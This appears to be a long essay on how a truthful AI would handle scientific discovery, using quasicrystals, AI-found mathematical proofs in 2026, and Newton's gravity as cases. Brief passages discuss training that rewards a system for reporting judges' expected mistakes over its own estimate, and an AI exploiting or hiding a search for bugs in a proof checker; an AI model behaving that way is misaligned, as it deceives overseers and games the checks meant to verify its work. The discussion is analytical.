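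Part of the disagreement may be about how much the early evidence had to establish. Twins small enough to fit inside 10 nanometres should have blurred the dots, so the case against them was already strong. But the early data left the actual structure underdetermined. Blech's model was an "icosahedral glass", in which 20-sided clusters all face the same way but are otherwise jumbled. According to Munro, such models could produce dots as sharp as those from the first alloys. Better samples were needed to rule out a glass. In 1987 a Japanese group made a stable quasicrystal from aluminium, copper and iron, which could grow slowly into larger and more perfect pieces, and its dots were too sharp for a glass to produce.

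### Pauling's twins and the new definition

Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, published a rival explanation in *Nature* in October 1985. He proposed that the alloy was made of ordinary cubic crystals, twinned so as to imitate an icosahedron. This required a very large unit cell (the block of atoms that a crystal repeats), with more than 1,000 atoms. He was still defending the approach in *Analysis of pulsed-neutron powder diffraction patterns of the icosahedral quasicrystals* (1991), where he assigned a cell of about 12,100 atoms to a different alloy, of palladium, silicon and uranium.

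The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem had described this kind of move in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). An experiment never tests a theory alone, because any prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions about the sample and the instruments. A failed prediction shows that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. Pauling kept the theory that every crystal has a repeating atomic pattern and gave up the assumptions that Shechtman had looked at a single crystal and that its unit cell was of ordinary size.

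Pauling's explanation was logically consistent. A repeating pattern with a big enough cell can imitate a non-repeating one as closely as anyone likes, and chemists have found repeating crystals that contain the same clusters of atoms as quasicrystals. Duhem thought that scientists have to use good sense to decide when to stop defending a theory in this way. Most scientists decided against Pauling because nobody found independent evidence of the structures he proposed, while the theory of quasicrystals also accounted for new alloys. Scientists have since had similar disputes about what materials made by a robotic laboratory contain.

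According to the *Comment on 3D Penrose Tiling of the Icosahedral Quasicrystalline Phase*, Pauling eventually suggested writing a joint paper with Shechtman, but Pauling's health failed first. The same text mentions another group's recent attempt to revive the twinning explanation at a much smaller scale, so Shechtman's claim had a few opponents even after the Nobel Prize.

In 1992 the International Union of Crystallography changed its definition of a crystal from one that required a "regularly ordered, repeating three-dimensional pattern" to "any solid having an essentially discrete diffraction diagram", meaning one that produces distinct dots. Lifshitz (2007) explains in *What is a crystal?* that the Union defined crystals by their diffraction data because it could not be sure it knew every way atoms can be ordered. He quotes the chemist István Hargittai, who called quasicrystals a "legalistic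 discovery", one that appears to break a law of nature because people had drawn their categories too narrowly.

The sentence "No crystal has five-fold symmetry" was true by definition in 1991 but false in 1993, because the definition of "crystal" had changed. The sentence "The atoms in this alloy are ordered, but their pattern does not repeat" was true under both definitions.

### What a truthful AI would have said

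Suppose that at each stage someone had asked an AI whether Shechtman's alloy had a new, non-repeating kind of order. To keep it truthful, its developers could have let it assert only what experts accept or only what somebody has proved or measured, or they could have required it to give calibrated probabilities.

The last of these rules requires a prior probability. Suppose the AI put the chance of a new kind of order at 1 in 1,000, with twins as the only alternative. Suppose also that the results of three checks (the narrowed beam, the absence of evenly spaced rows, and the French images) were each 30 times as likely if the order was real as if the crystals were twinned. Bayes' rule then raises the probability to about 3% after the first check, 47% after the second and 96% after the third. These inputs are invented, and the checks were not fully independent, but the example shows how quickly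 a calibrated estimate could have moved.

| Date | Only what experts accept | Only what is proved or measured | Calibrated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1982, after the first check for twins | "No, these are twins" | Reports the sharp ten-fold pattern and the theorem about repeating patterns, and gives no verdict | About 3% |
| November 1984, on publication | Probably still "twins" | Adds that non-repeating patterns can give sharp dots | About 47% |
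| 1985, after the French images and Pauling's letter | No answer, because experts disagree | Adds the images, and perhaps that the alloy is not twinned | About 96% |
| Around 1990, with stable samples | "Yes" in some fields, disputed in others | "Yes" | Close to 100% |
| 2011, Nobel Prize | "Yes" | "Yes" | Close to 100% |

The first rule would have done the most damage. In 1982 the AI would have told Shechtman the same false thing he was already hearing from everyone else. The rule is also hard to apply when experts disagree. Gratias and Quiquandon write that European scientists accepted quasicrystals easily, while most American crystallographers stayed out of the field for years. About four years after the first publication, Steinhardt's *'Quasicrystal' Investigation Is Mounting* still described a "protracted debate". An AI could have judged the claim true in 1985 or several years later,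 depending on which experts it counted.

An AI that always sided with experts would usually be right, because most claims to have overturned a basic rule turn out to be false. Polywater, a supposed new form of water that caused great excitement in the 1960s, turned out to be water with impurities, and Shechtman feared for his career partly because chemists remembered it. But the AI's errors would be concentrated among the discoveries that matter most.

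Under the second rule, the AI would have avoided the false answer but said nothing about the true one for several years. The rule also relies on someone to separate what is proved from what is only familiar, which crystallographers had failed to do. Steinhardt (2012) recalls that the idea of quasicrystals met resistance because it seemed to contradict proven mathematical theorems. The theorems were sound, but they applied only to repeating patterns. An AI that had learned from the textbooks might have listed "crystals are periodic" as a measured fact, since every crystal studied in two centuries had fitted.

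An AI that reported calibrated probabilities would not have suppressed the claim at any date. In 1982 it would have given the claim only a 3% chance, but that is thirty times the starting figure, and a reader could have seen that another check was worthwhile. The weak point is the prior. If the AI had started from one in a million, the same three checks would have raised the probability to only about 3%. If it had mistaken the rule against five-fold order for a theorem covering all solids, it would have started from zero, which no evidence can raise under Bayes' rule.

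### Who would judge, and how

Evans and colleagues use "true" in its ordinary sense, in which "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. In that sense, Shechtman's claim was true in 1982, whatever anyone thought of it. But judges can compare a statement with the world only through evidence, so Evans and colleagues propose a standard that forbids only what they call negligent falsehoods. A statement breaks this standard if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI of the time could feasibly have recognised this.

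The judges might be a small group of experts, a decentralised system such as Wikipedia or a prediction market, or other AI systems. They would certify an AI before its release and rule on complaints afterwards. For an ambiguous sentence such as "no crystal has five-fold symmetry", they would weigh each meaning by how likely listeners are to understand it that way. To decide whether a falsehood was negligent, they could compare it with what similar systems say in the same situation. Alternatively, they could give statements accuracy scores between 0 and 1 and train benchmark systems to predict those scores. A statement would then count as negligent only if both the judges and the benchmark systems scored it too low.

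In 1982 this procedure would probably have failed. If an AI had stated flatly that the alloy had five-fold order, a panel of crystallographers would have given it a very low score. The benchmark systems would have scored it low too, because they were trained to predict such panels. The test for negligence should protect an AI from blame for errors it could not have avoided, but it doesn't when the judges are wrong and the benchmark imitates them. A prediction market might have done better if Shechtman had been able to bet in it, though nobody at the time could have said which result would settle the bet.

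Evans and colleagues foresee the general objection that standards of truthfulness could entrench current opinion or be captured by political interests, either of which would make mistakes harder to correct. They reply that a truthful AI should be free to state almost any opinion if it adds a suitable caveat. For example, it could say that the judges would probably call its next statement false, and that it is making the statement so that they can reconsider. Evans and colleagues treat any ban on opinions with such caveats as a warning sign. They also want judges to rely on evidence over precedent, to keep reviewing their decisions, and where possible to reverse a penalty if the statement turns out to be true.

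This reply deals with outright suppression, since an AI could have told Shechtman, "It seems to me that this is a new kind of order, but nearly all crystallographers would disagree." It works less well for conveying how seriously to take the claim. One of the paper's examples of an acceptable statement is a properly hedged claim that the Earth is flat, and the same hedge on both claims would make them sound equally doubtful.

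Probabilities could separate them, but the standard for probabilities is stricter. Evans and colleagues distinguish an unconfident claim, which invites the listener to look elsewhere, from a confident claim about a probability. Judges may call the confident kind negligent if they think the figure is too high or too low. Judges who thought the right answer was 1% could have penalized an AI that firmly said 47% in November 1984. The rule requiring calibrated probabilities would then have become a rule requiring deference to experts, because experts would have been enforcing it. Judges could avoid this by scoring probabilities only after the facts are known, but for quasicrystals that would have meant waiting for years.

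### What developers can reward

The same difficulty arises earlier, when developers train the system. Friedl and colleagues divide the facts about any situation into those the developers can observe and those that are latent, or hidden from them. In 1982, the dots on the photograph were observable, but the arrangement of the atoms was latent. Developers can directly reward true answers only when the questions are about facts they can observe. For other questions, they reward answers that match their own best guess.

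Besides their impossibility result for judges who make no mistakes during training, they have a harsher result for judges who do make mistakes. If the system can learn to predict the mistakes, every system capable enough to earn the highest reward in all circumstances will be dishonest, because it will report what the judges would say instead of its own best estimate.

Suppose developers in 1982 had trained an AI on thousands of diffraction patterns labelled by crystallographers, who marked every five-fold pattern "twins". The AI would have learned this mistake very easily. Even if its own model of the atoms had pointed to a new kind of order, training would have rewarded it more for answering "twins". The developers could have left the doubtful patterns out of the training data, but then nothing in training would have rewarded the right answer about them. Or they could have done experiments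 with purer samples and sharper images to make more of the facts observable.

The theorem also assumes that the developers and the system share one list of possible answers. If the labels had been "crystal", "twinned crystal" and "glass", a system that had worked out that the material was a quasicrystal could not have given that answer. Friedl and colleagues leave this problem to future work, but it seems most likely to occur with new discoveries.

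They add that their results also apply to systems that are not agents, such as Scientist AI. Scientist AI would treat an expert consensus as a record of what people claim, so it would not have had to accept the label "twins". Before April 1982, though, it would have had little evidence against that label.

### Hypotheses, most of them false

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a single observation can refute a general theory, but no number of observations can prove one. Two hundred years of measurements had supported the rule that all crystals repeat when Shechtman put a counterexample under the microscope. Popper concluded that science advances when people propose bold theories and try hard to refute them. Most of these theories will be false, and they are improbable from the start because a theory with more content can be wrong in more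 ways. "This alloy gives sharp dots" is a much safer but much less informative claim than "its atoms follow a three-dimensional version of Penrose's tiling". An AI rewarded only for saying things that are probably true would learn to prefer the safer claim.

False hypotheses can be useful too. Blech's model, a glass of jumbled clusters, gave the material an unrealistically low density, and better samples later ruled out this kind of glass. But the diffraction spots calculated from the model fell in the right places, and Gratias and Quiquandon credit it with giving Shechtman enough confidence to write up his results. If Blech had used only models he knew to be true, Shechtman might have taken longer to publish the discovery.

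A truth rule need not forbid any of this, because a hypothesis is not an assertion. "Suppose that 20-sided clusters join at their edges" is neither true nor false, and "then the dots would fall here" can be true even if no such clusters exist. Evans and colleagues similarly allow fiction if the AI first explains that it is telling a story, and they expect truthful systems to help find hypotheses worth testing. All three rules could therefore permit hypotheses if they apply only to what the AI asserts. The judges would also have to respect this distinction during training, because if they marked down every passage containing a false sentence, the AI might stop offering hypotheses even though no rule forbade them.

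Proposing a hypothesis for testing does usually imply one assertion, that the test is worth doing. Expected information gain is one way to check this, but it undervalues tests of unlikely hypotheses. If a hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true, even a perfect test yields only 0.08 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for an evenly balanced question. An AI that ranked experiments by this measure alone would have placed Shechtman's check for twins well below many routine measurements. Yet the check needed only more time at a microscope he was already using, and a surprising result would have mattered to everyone who worked on solids. In April 1982 Shechtman judged that this importance outweighed the long odds and went back to the microscope.

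## Mathematical proofs found by AI in 2026

In 2026, AI systems settled several mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades, and they needed no new measurements. Judging the results was also much quicker than it had been for Shechtman's crystals, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof and a computer can check one.

### Two old conjectures that were false

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2n. Erdős found arrangements with slightly more pairs and conjectured that no arrangement has many more. Specifically, for any ε above 0, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

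OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this conjecture. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the exact result is that for some fixed ε above 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs one unit apart. The mathematicians Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. Counting pairs in particular arrangements could not have settled the conjecture, because it is about what happens as n grows without limit.

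The model seems to have worked out a consequence of things people already knew. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, says the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". It used familiar tools, but nobody seems to have applied them to this problem before.

A counterexample from July is short enough to check by hand. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map with three inputs and three outputs has nine derivatives, each measuring how fast one output changes as one input changes. The Jacobian determinant combines these into one number at each point. If that number isn't zero, the map never sends two different points close enough to that point to the same place.

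The Jacobian conjecture says that if the Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse. This would mean that the map never sends two different points to the same place, however far apart they are. With one variable, the conjecture is easy to prove, because a polynomial with a constant non-zero slope is a straight line. The spiral ramp of a car park suggests how the conjecture might fail with more variables. Seen from above, nearby points on the ramp are in different places, but points one full turn apart coincide.

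Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* reports that he found it with the company's model Fable 5. The mathematician Terence Tao sets it out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. With inputs x, y and z, the outputs are

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

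F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To refute the conjecture, a reader needs to find two points with the same image and confirm that the determinant is a non-zero constant. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term with x or y in it disappears, which leaves (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so

F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

F₂ = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

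F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The two points have the same image, so the map cannot have an inverse.

The determinant is easiest to compute where x = 0. The nine derivatives there are:

| | As x changes | As y changes | As z changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| F₁ | 3yz + 7y³ | 8y | 1 |
| F₂ | 3z + 12y² | 1 | 0 |
| F₃ | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The determinant adds and subtracts six products, each of which takes one entry from every row and every column. When x is 0, five of the products contain a zero. The sixth, 1 × 1 × 2, is subtracted, so the determinant is −2 for all y and z. When x is not 0, the entries are longer, but everything except −2 cancels. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* includes a short piece of code that does the whole calculation. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also confirmed the result with Isabelle, a program for checking proofs, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample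 to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. By Tao's count, about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant had to vanish at once, so a blind search would almost certainly have failed. Mathematicians have since explained that the map works because it is a disguised form of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A cubic with three different linear factors can come from three such pairs, since any of them can serve as the linear polynomial. This is why a third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), also goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). The conjecture is still open in two variables.

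### Why deduction is enough

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture follows from the ordinary rules of algebra, so anyone who accepts those rules has to accept that the conjecture is false. Given the rules alone, the correct probability that it was true had always been 0. Mathematicians gave it a higher probability because nobody had found the right calculation. By contrast, no calculation can improve the chemist's 23% until someone tests the drug.

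In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the announcement, whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample appeared. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and that the problem was still open. The answer was false but probably honest, because it matched everything published before July. The weather station with the jammed gauge also gave false answers, but it needed another reading to correct them, whereas Claude could have corrected itself by doing the algebra if someone had shown it the map.

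Mathematicians increasingly write longer proofs in Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. Lean relies on a small trusted program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier results (Breitner, *Riemann con leche*, 2026).

This also gives AI systems something to learn from. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* describes how they can learn to prove theorems in Lean. Roughly, a system writes a proof, Lean accepts or rejects it, and training rewards accepted proofs. In most sciences, comparable feedback comes from experiments, which are slower and often ambiguous. When Lean rejects a proof, it usually identifies the step that failed. A rejection doesn't show that the theorem is false, since another proof may work.

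### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from one well-understood series. If it is true, mathematicians can estimate how many prime numbers there are up to any given size about as accurately as possible. Computers had located more than ten trillion zeros, all of them on the line, but a single later zero off the line could still have refuted the hypothesis, much as one alloy refuted the rule that all crystals have a repeating atomic pattern.

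On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude. He released it only as Lean code, which runs to about 17 million lines. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that this is more than all the Lean code people have ever written.

Mathematicians confirmed within a day that the proof was correct, though nobody could have read all of it in that time. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate programs confirmed that the theorem it proved matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the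 Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

Using several checkers mattered because any one of them could have a bug. Breitner writes that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found a number of bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, though he had never seen one try this unless asked to. His own checker, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof, if standard set theory is sound.

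People did have to make some observations, because they ran programs and looked at the output. But they were observing computers to find out whether a proof was valid, and they learned nothing new about prime numbers from measurement.

People know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't yet understand the proof well. Alpöge says that he announced a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 265-page draft guide written with the help of AI, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it leaves unproved. The Clay Mathematics Institute welcomed the proof in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), but said that the principles behind its million-dollar prize include both correctness and broad acceptance based on understanding. The checkers were enough if knowledge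 means knowing what is true, but mathematicians still have work to do if it includes knowing why.

### Whether the search was an experiment

A finished proof shows little of the search behind it. According to The New York Times, OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours on a famous problem about fluid flow, or about a century of work for a single agent. Alpöge recalls finding the pieces of the Riemann argument "through incredible confusion with Claude". Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who contributed to a companion paper on the unit distance result, told Scientific American that AIs can keep working in difficult territory for longer than people without being overwhelmed.

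Searching for a proof resembles experimental work in some ways. A system tries an idea that may or may not work, gets a result it cannot control, and changes its approach if the idea fails. If the system assigns a lemma (a smaller result needed for a proof) a 50% chance of being true, proving or disproving it provides one bit of information.

But trying out a lemma doesn't change anything about numbers. With unlimited computing power, a system could work out the checker's output in advance and would learn nothing from running it, but the chemist still could not have predicted the outcome of her trial. The search therefore used an experimental method, but all the evidence for the result came from deduction.

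These proofs apparently required someone or something to carry out many rounds of trial and revision. OpenAI used agents for the fluid problem, and Alpöge worked with Claude over several weeks. He says he guided Claude to the right setting and that it far outpaced him near the end. People also chose which problems to work on. So the proofs show that an AI can produce new mathematics without observation, but they do not show that it can do so without acting as an agent.

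Supporters of Scientist AI could reply that ordinary code might run the search, while the generator suggests steps and the estimator or a proof checker judges them. That seems feasible, since none of it requires a laboratory.

### False steps and true results

A rule that an AI may assert only truths could apply to its final answer alone or to everything it writes while working toward that answer. The choice makes little difference for a finished proof, because even a proof by contradiction only assumes a false statement and never asserts it.

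Requiring every intermediate statement to be true would greatly change how a system searches for a proof. The system could not write "this lemma holds, so the next step is to bound the sum" until it had proved the lemma. Mathematicians often assume a lemma first, check whether it would give them the theorem, and only then try to prove it. Under the strict rule, the system would have to prove many lemmas that turn out to be useless.

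The system could instead treat the lemma like any other hypothesis, by labeling it as an assumption or giving it a probability. It would then need well-calibrated probabilities for many guesses, but a checker could eventually settle many of them, which would show how accurate the probabilities were.

Letting the system guess freely and checking only the final proof is simpler. This carries little risk in mathematics, because a sound checker will not accept a false lemma. The risk would be greater in a field with no such checker. A false claim in the system's working about how the liver breaks down a drug could end up in its answer, and nobody might notice the error until patients took the drug.

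The working also matters for safety, because people may read it to find out what a system is trying to do. If a rule covered only the final theorem, a system could hide that it was looking for a bug in the checker without breaking the rule. It seems better to allow wrong guesses about lemmas but require the system to be honest about its own plans.

### What the Yang–Mills proof leaves open

In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that physicists now use to describe every fundamental force except gravity. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) explains that physicists do this with well-tested approximations and simulations. They lacked a proof that the exact quantum theory exists, meaning that some mathematical object satisfies a precise set of axioms. OpenAI produced such a proof in Lean for "pure" Yang–Mills theory, which leaves out matter particles such as quarks.

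OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five physicists, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross. The Lean code compiled, but the committee also had to check whether its definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross et al., 2026) reports that checking the definitions was the hard part. The theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that it had constructed Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, which the construction passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work it built on.

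A truth rule enforced by a proof checker would have missed the first of these problems, because the original theorem and every step in its proof were true. The announcement in English overstated the theorem, and only people who knew the subject could tell. A similar error could occur wherever an AI proves something in a formal language and then reports it in ordinary words.

Even a perfectly matched theorem would not show that the theory describes nature. *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback et al., 2026) uses Lean to prove that a much simpler quantum theory, in which particles never interact, satisfies a similar set of axioms. Real particles do interact. Both theories are well defined, so physicists need measurements, though perhaps not many, to decide which is closer to the truth. Their confidence in Yang–Mills theory came from decades of experiments, and OpenAI's proof would still be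 valid if a future experiment contradicted the theory's predictions.

AI systems are also getting good at working out what physical theories imply. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test using problems that physicists had solved but never published, so that no model could have memorised the answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them. Experimenters can use calculations like these to work out what to expect if a theory is right. The calculations can also count against a theory when its predictions contradict existing measurements or its assumptions contradict one another. If Yang–Mills theory had been shown to be inconsistent, physicists would have known without a new experiment that it could not be exactly right. The proof ruled out inconsistency for the pure theory, but experiments must still determine whether the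 theory describes the real strong force.

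## The falling apple, Neptune and Vulcan: how far a few observations go

An AI that studies nature needs some observations, unlike one that proves theorems, but it may not need many. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about superintelligent AI, argues in his 2008 story *That Alien Message* that people use observations very inefficiently. If he is right, an AI that only asserts truths might discover a great deal from data people already have.

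In the story, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes a picture of a universe with different physics. More pictures arrive ten years apart, and people work out much of that physics from them. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might guess the theory from the first frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

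He claims only that it would invent the theory "as a hypothesis", and he allows that Newton's older theory might still seem more probable. He also accepts that, on average, one more bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining probability, and that repetition adds nothing. This limit matters even in his story, where two theories survive the first picture and years of work by the best scientists on Earth cannot decide between them. The first 128 bits of the second picture rule out the leading versions of one theory.

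### What three frames show

Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second and the apple starts to fall at the first frame. After t seconds it has fallen

d = ½ × g × t²

where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. That gives 5.4 mm at the second frame and 21.8 mm at the third. If each pixel covers 1 mm, the camera records 0, 5 and 22. The apple seems to fall 5 mm in the first interval and 17 mm in the next, which implies an acceleration of 10.8 metres per second squared, about 10% too high. A clever program could do much better by using the shading along the apple's edge to locate it to a fraction of a pixel.

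It still could not detect general relativity. Near the Earth's surface, the theory's corrections to Newton are of the order of

GM ÷ (r × c²)

where G is the gravitational constant, M and r are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. This comes to about 0.7 parts in a billion. Over 22 mm, it amounts to about 15 trillionths of a metre, which is less than the width of an atom. A pixel is about 65 million times wider. Even a perfect camera might not help, because under Newton's theory a very slightly heavier or lighter Earth would make the apple fall in almost exactly the same way.

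A computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that the frames would not even support Newton's theory of gravity, which holds that all masses attract one another. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. In ten seconds this force would move each apple about a billionth of a metre. A video would therefore show the two apples falling side by side without approaching each other, which would look like evidence against Newton's theory to an AI that did not know about the Earth.

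The AI could keep Newton's theory by supposing that an object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple lies outside the picture. But it seems simpler to suppose that the ground exerts the same pull on everything, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. As titotal points out, nobody performs an experiment like Henry Cavendish's by accident. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a very delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts.

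Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that the frames show much more than a fall. They contain shadows, colours and perhaps drops of water that bend light, and they are evidence that apples exist and that somebody built a camera. Many possible laws of physics would allow none of this. An AI with enormous computing power could check which simple laws lead to apples.

This is a better argument than any based on the apple's motion, but it assumes that the picture shows a real apple. The pictures in titotal's essay came from two computer graphics programs, neither of which included Newton's theory or Einstein's. An AI might still reason about the universe of whoever made the pictures, but its conclusions would depend heavily on what it assumed about their maker.

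Part of the disagreement is about what "hypothesis" means. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the AI would give Newton's theory a high probability and Einstein's a fairly high one, which three frames cannot justify. If the AI only has to include general relativity somewhere in its list of hypotheses, the claim is plausible but much weaker. A program that wrote out every short equation would eventually produce Einstein's, and titotal notes that a monkey at a typewriter could do the same.

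### How simplicity helps to choose a theory

Three frames fit infinitely many laws of motion. Let n be the number of frames since the apple's release, and let k be any number at all. The distances in millimetres fit the formula

d = 5.4 × n² + k × n × (n − 1) × (n − 2)

The last term is zero when n is 0, 1 or 2, so every value of k matches the three frames. By the fourth frame, the apple will have fallen 49 mm if k is 0, but only 1 mm if k is −8, because it will have turned round and gone almost all the way back up. A fourth frame would determine k, but somebody could then add another term that is zero at all four frames.

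A reasoner that prefers simple theories would choose k = 0. Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis a computer program can express and gives shorter programs more weight. Scientist AI's prior probabilities would penalise longer theories in much the same way. If it takes 10 bits to specify k, a law with that particular k starts out about 1,000 times less probable than the law without it.

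This preference is a bet that the world is simple, and it adds no information about the object in the picture. The bet succeeds for an apple but might well fail for a leaf, which can slow down, flutter and drift sideways.

It is also hard to say whether Newton's theory or Einstein's is simpler. Newton's law of gravity has fewer symbols if one takes ordinary flat space for granted, but Einstein's main equation fits on one short line for a reader who already knows the mathematics of curved spaces, as a superintelligence presumably would. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that changing the programming language can change the length of the shortest program for something, but only by up to a fixed number of bits. That number hardly matters with plenty of data, but with three frames it could determine which theory comes first, since a difference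 of 20 bits changes the odds by a factor of about a million.

An AI can also predict well without finding a simple law. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that learned to predict the paths of planets accurately, but the forces it implied followed a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each task. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) points out that this happened even with training sets of 20 billion tokens (small pieces of data). More orbits alone did not lead the model to Newton's law, so it may need a stronger built-in preference for simple explanations.

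### What thinking can add to data

A theorem called the data processing inequality states exactly what thinking cannot do. Let θ be the thing someone wants to know, such as which theory of gravity is true. Let D be the data and f(D) anything that a person or machine works out from the data. The mutual information I(θ; D) is the expected information gain about θ from the data, in bits. The theorem is

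I(θ; f(D)) ≤ I(θ; D)

Processing data cannot yield more information about the world than the data contained. Xie writes in *Lecture 4*, "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference".

The proof is short. Someone who has both D and f(D) knows no more about θ than someone who has D alone, because f(D) comes entirely from D. The information in the pair is also the information in f(D), plus whatever D adds once f(D) is known:

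I(θ; D) = I(θ; f(D)) + I(θ; D given f(D))

The last term cannot be negative, which proves the inequality. If it is zero, the processing has lost no relevant information. For example, the number of heads in a series of coin tosses contains all the information in the tosses about whether the coin is biased, so a statistician can ignore their order.

*Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin, 2026; first published in 1984) proves a related result for individual objects instead of averages. Levin compares processing irrelevant data to torturing a witness who knows nothing about the crime.

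If Newton's and Einstein's theories predict the same pixels in all three frames, I(θ; D) is zero, and no analyst, however intelligent, can use those frames to help choose between the theories. The AI may still prefer one, but only because of its starting assumptions or other data.

Thinking is still useful despite the theorem. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a program that became better than any human at chess by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. By the standard measures it gained almost no information, because the rules of chess already determine the best moves, but nobody could have found those moves just by reading the rules. The mathematical proofs that AI systems found in 2026 are similar. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) makes the general point that processing can reveal structure that a reasoner with limited computing power could not otherwise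 use. Unlike AlphaZero, though, physicists don't start with the complete rules and are still trying to discover them.

Real AI systems may also fall far short of what the theorem allows. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on rows of black and white cells. At each step, a rule sets each cell's new colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The models had to predict the row after 48 steps. They made steady progress with rule 54 but none with rule 30. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could have tried all 256 possible rules. This supports Yudkowsky's view that people and machines learn much less from data than the data contain.

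Sometimes the data limit what can be predicted. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) discusses chaotic systems such as the weather, in which small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubled every day, measuring today's weather twice as precisely would give only one more day of equally good forecasts. A smarter forecaster with the same instruments could not make up for the missing precision.

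### One planet that existed and one that did not

The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice used the same reasoning to predict a new planet. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the path that Newton's theory implied. Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He worked out where the unknown planet should be and wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. On 23 September 1846, the day the letter arrived, Galle and his assistant Heinrich d'Arrest compared the sky with a new star chart and found Neptune. According to *The History of Astrometry* (2012), it was within one degree of the predicted place.

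Astronomers had seen Neptune before without recognising it as a planet. Galle used Le Verrier's calculation to decide where to look, and his observation confirmed that the planet was there.

Mercury presented a similar problem. Its orbit is an ellipse whose closest point to the Sun, the perihelion, moves slowly around the Sun. According to Laskar's *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017), Le Verrier studied the orbit using twelve observed crossings of Mercury in front of the Sun between 1697 and 1832, and unpublished measurements from the Paris Observatory. His prediction of when the 1845 crossing would begin was off by 18 seconds, while the Berlin tables were off by 77.

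In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's perihelion was advancing by 38 arcseconds a century more than the known planets could explain. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) He proposed that another planet, or a group of small bodies, was orbiting closer to the Sun than Mercury. That same year Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer, reported that he had seen a small object cross the Sun. Le Verrier visited him and soon announced the discovery of a planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades but never confirmed it. Le Verrier died in 1877, still convinced that it existed.

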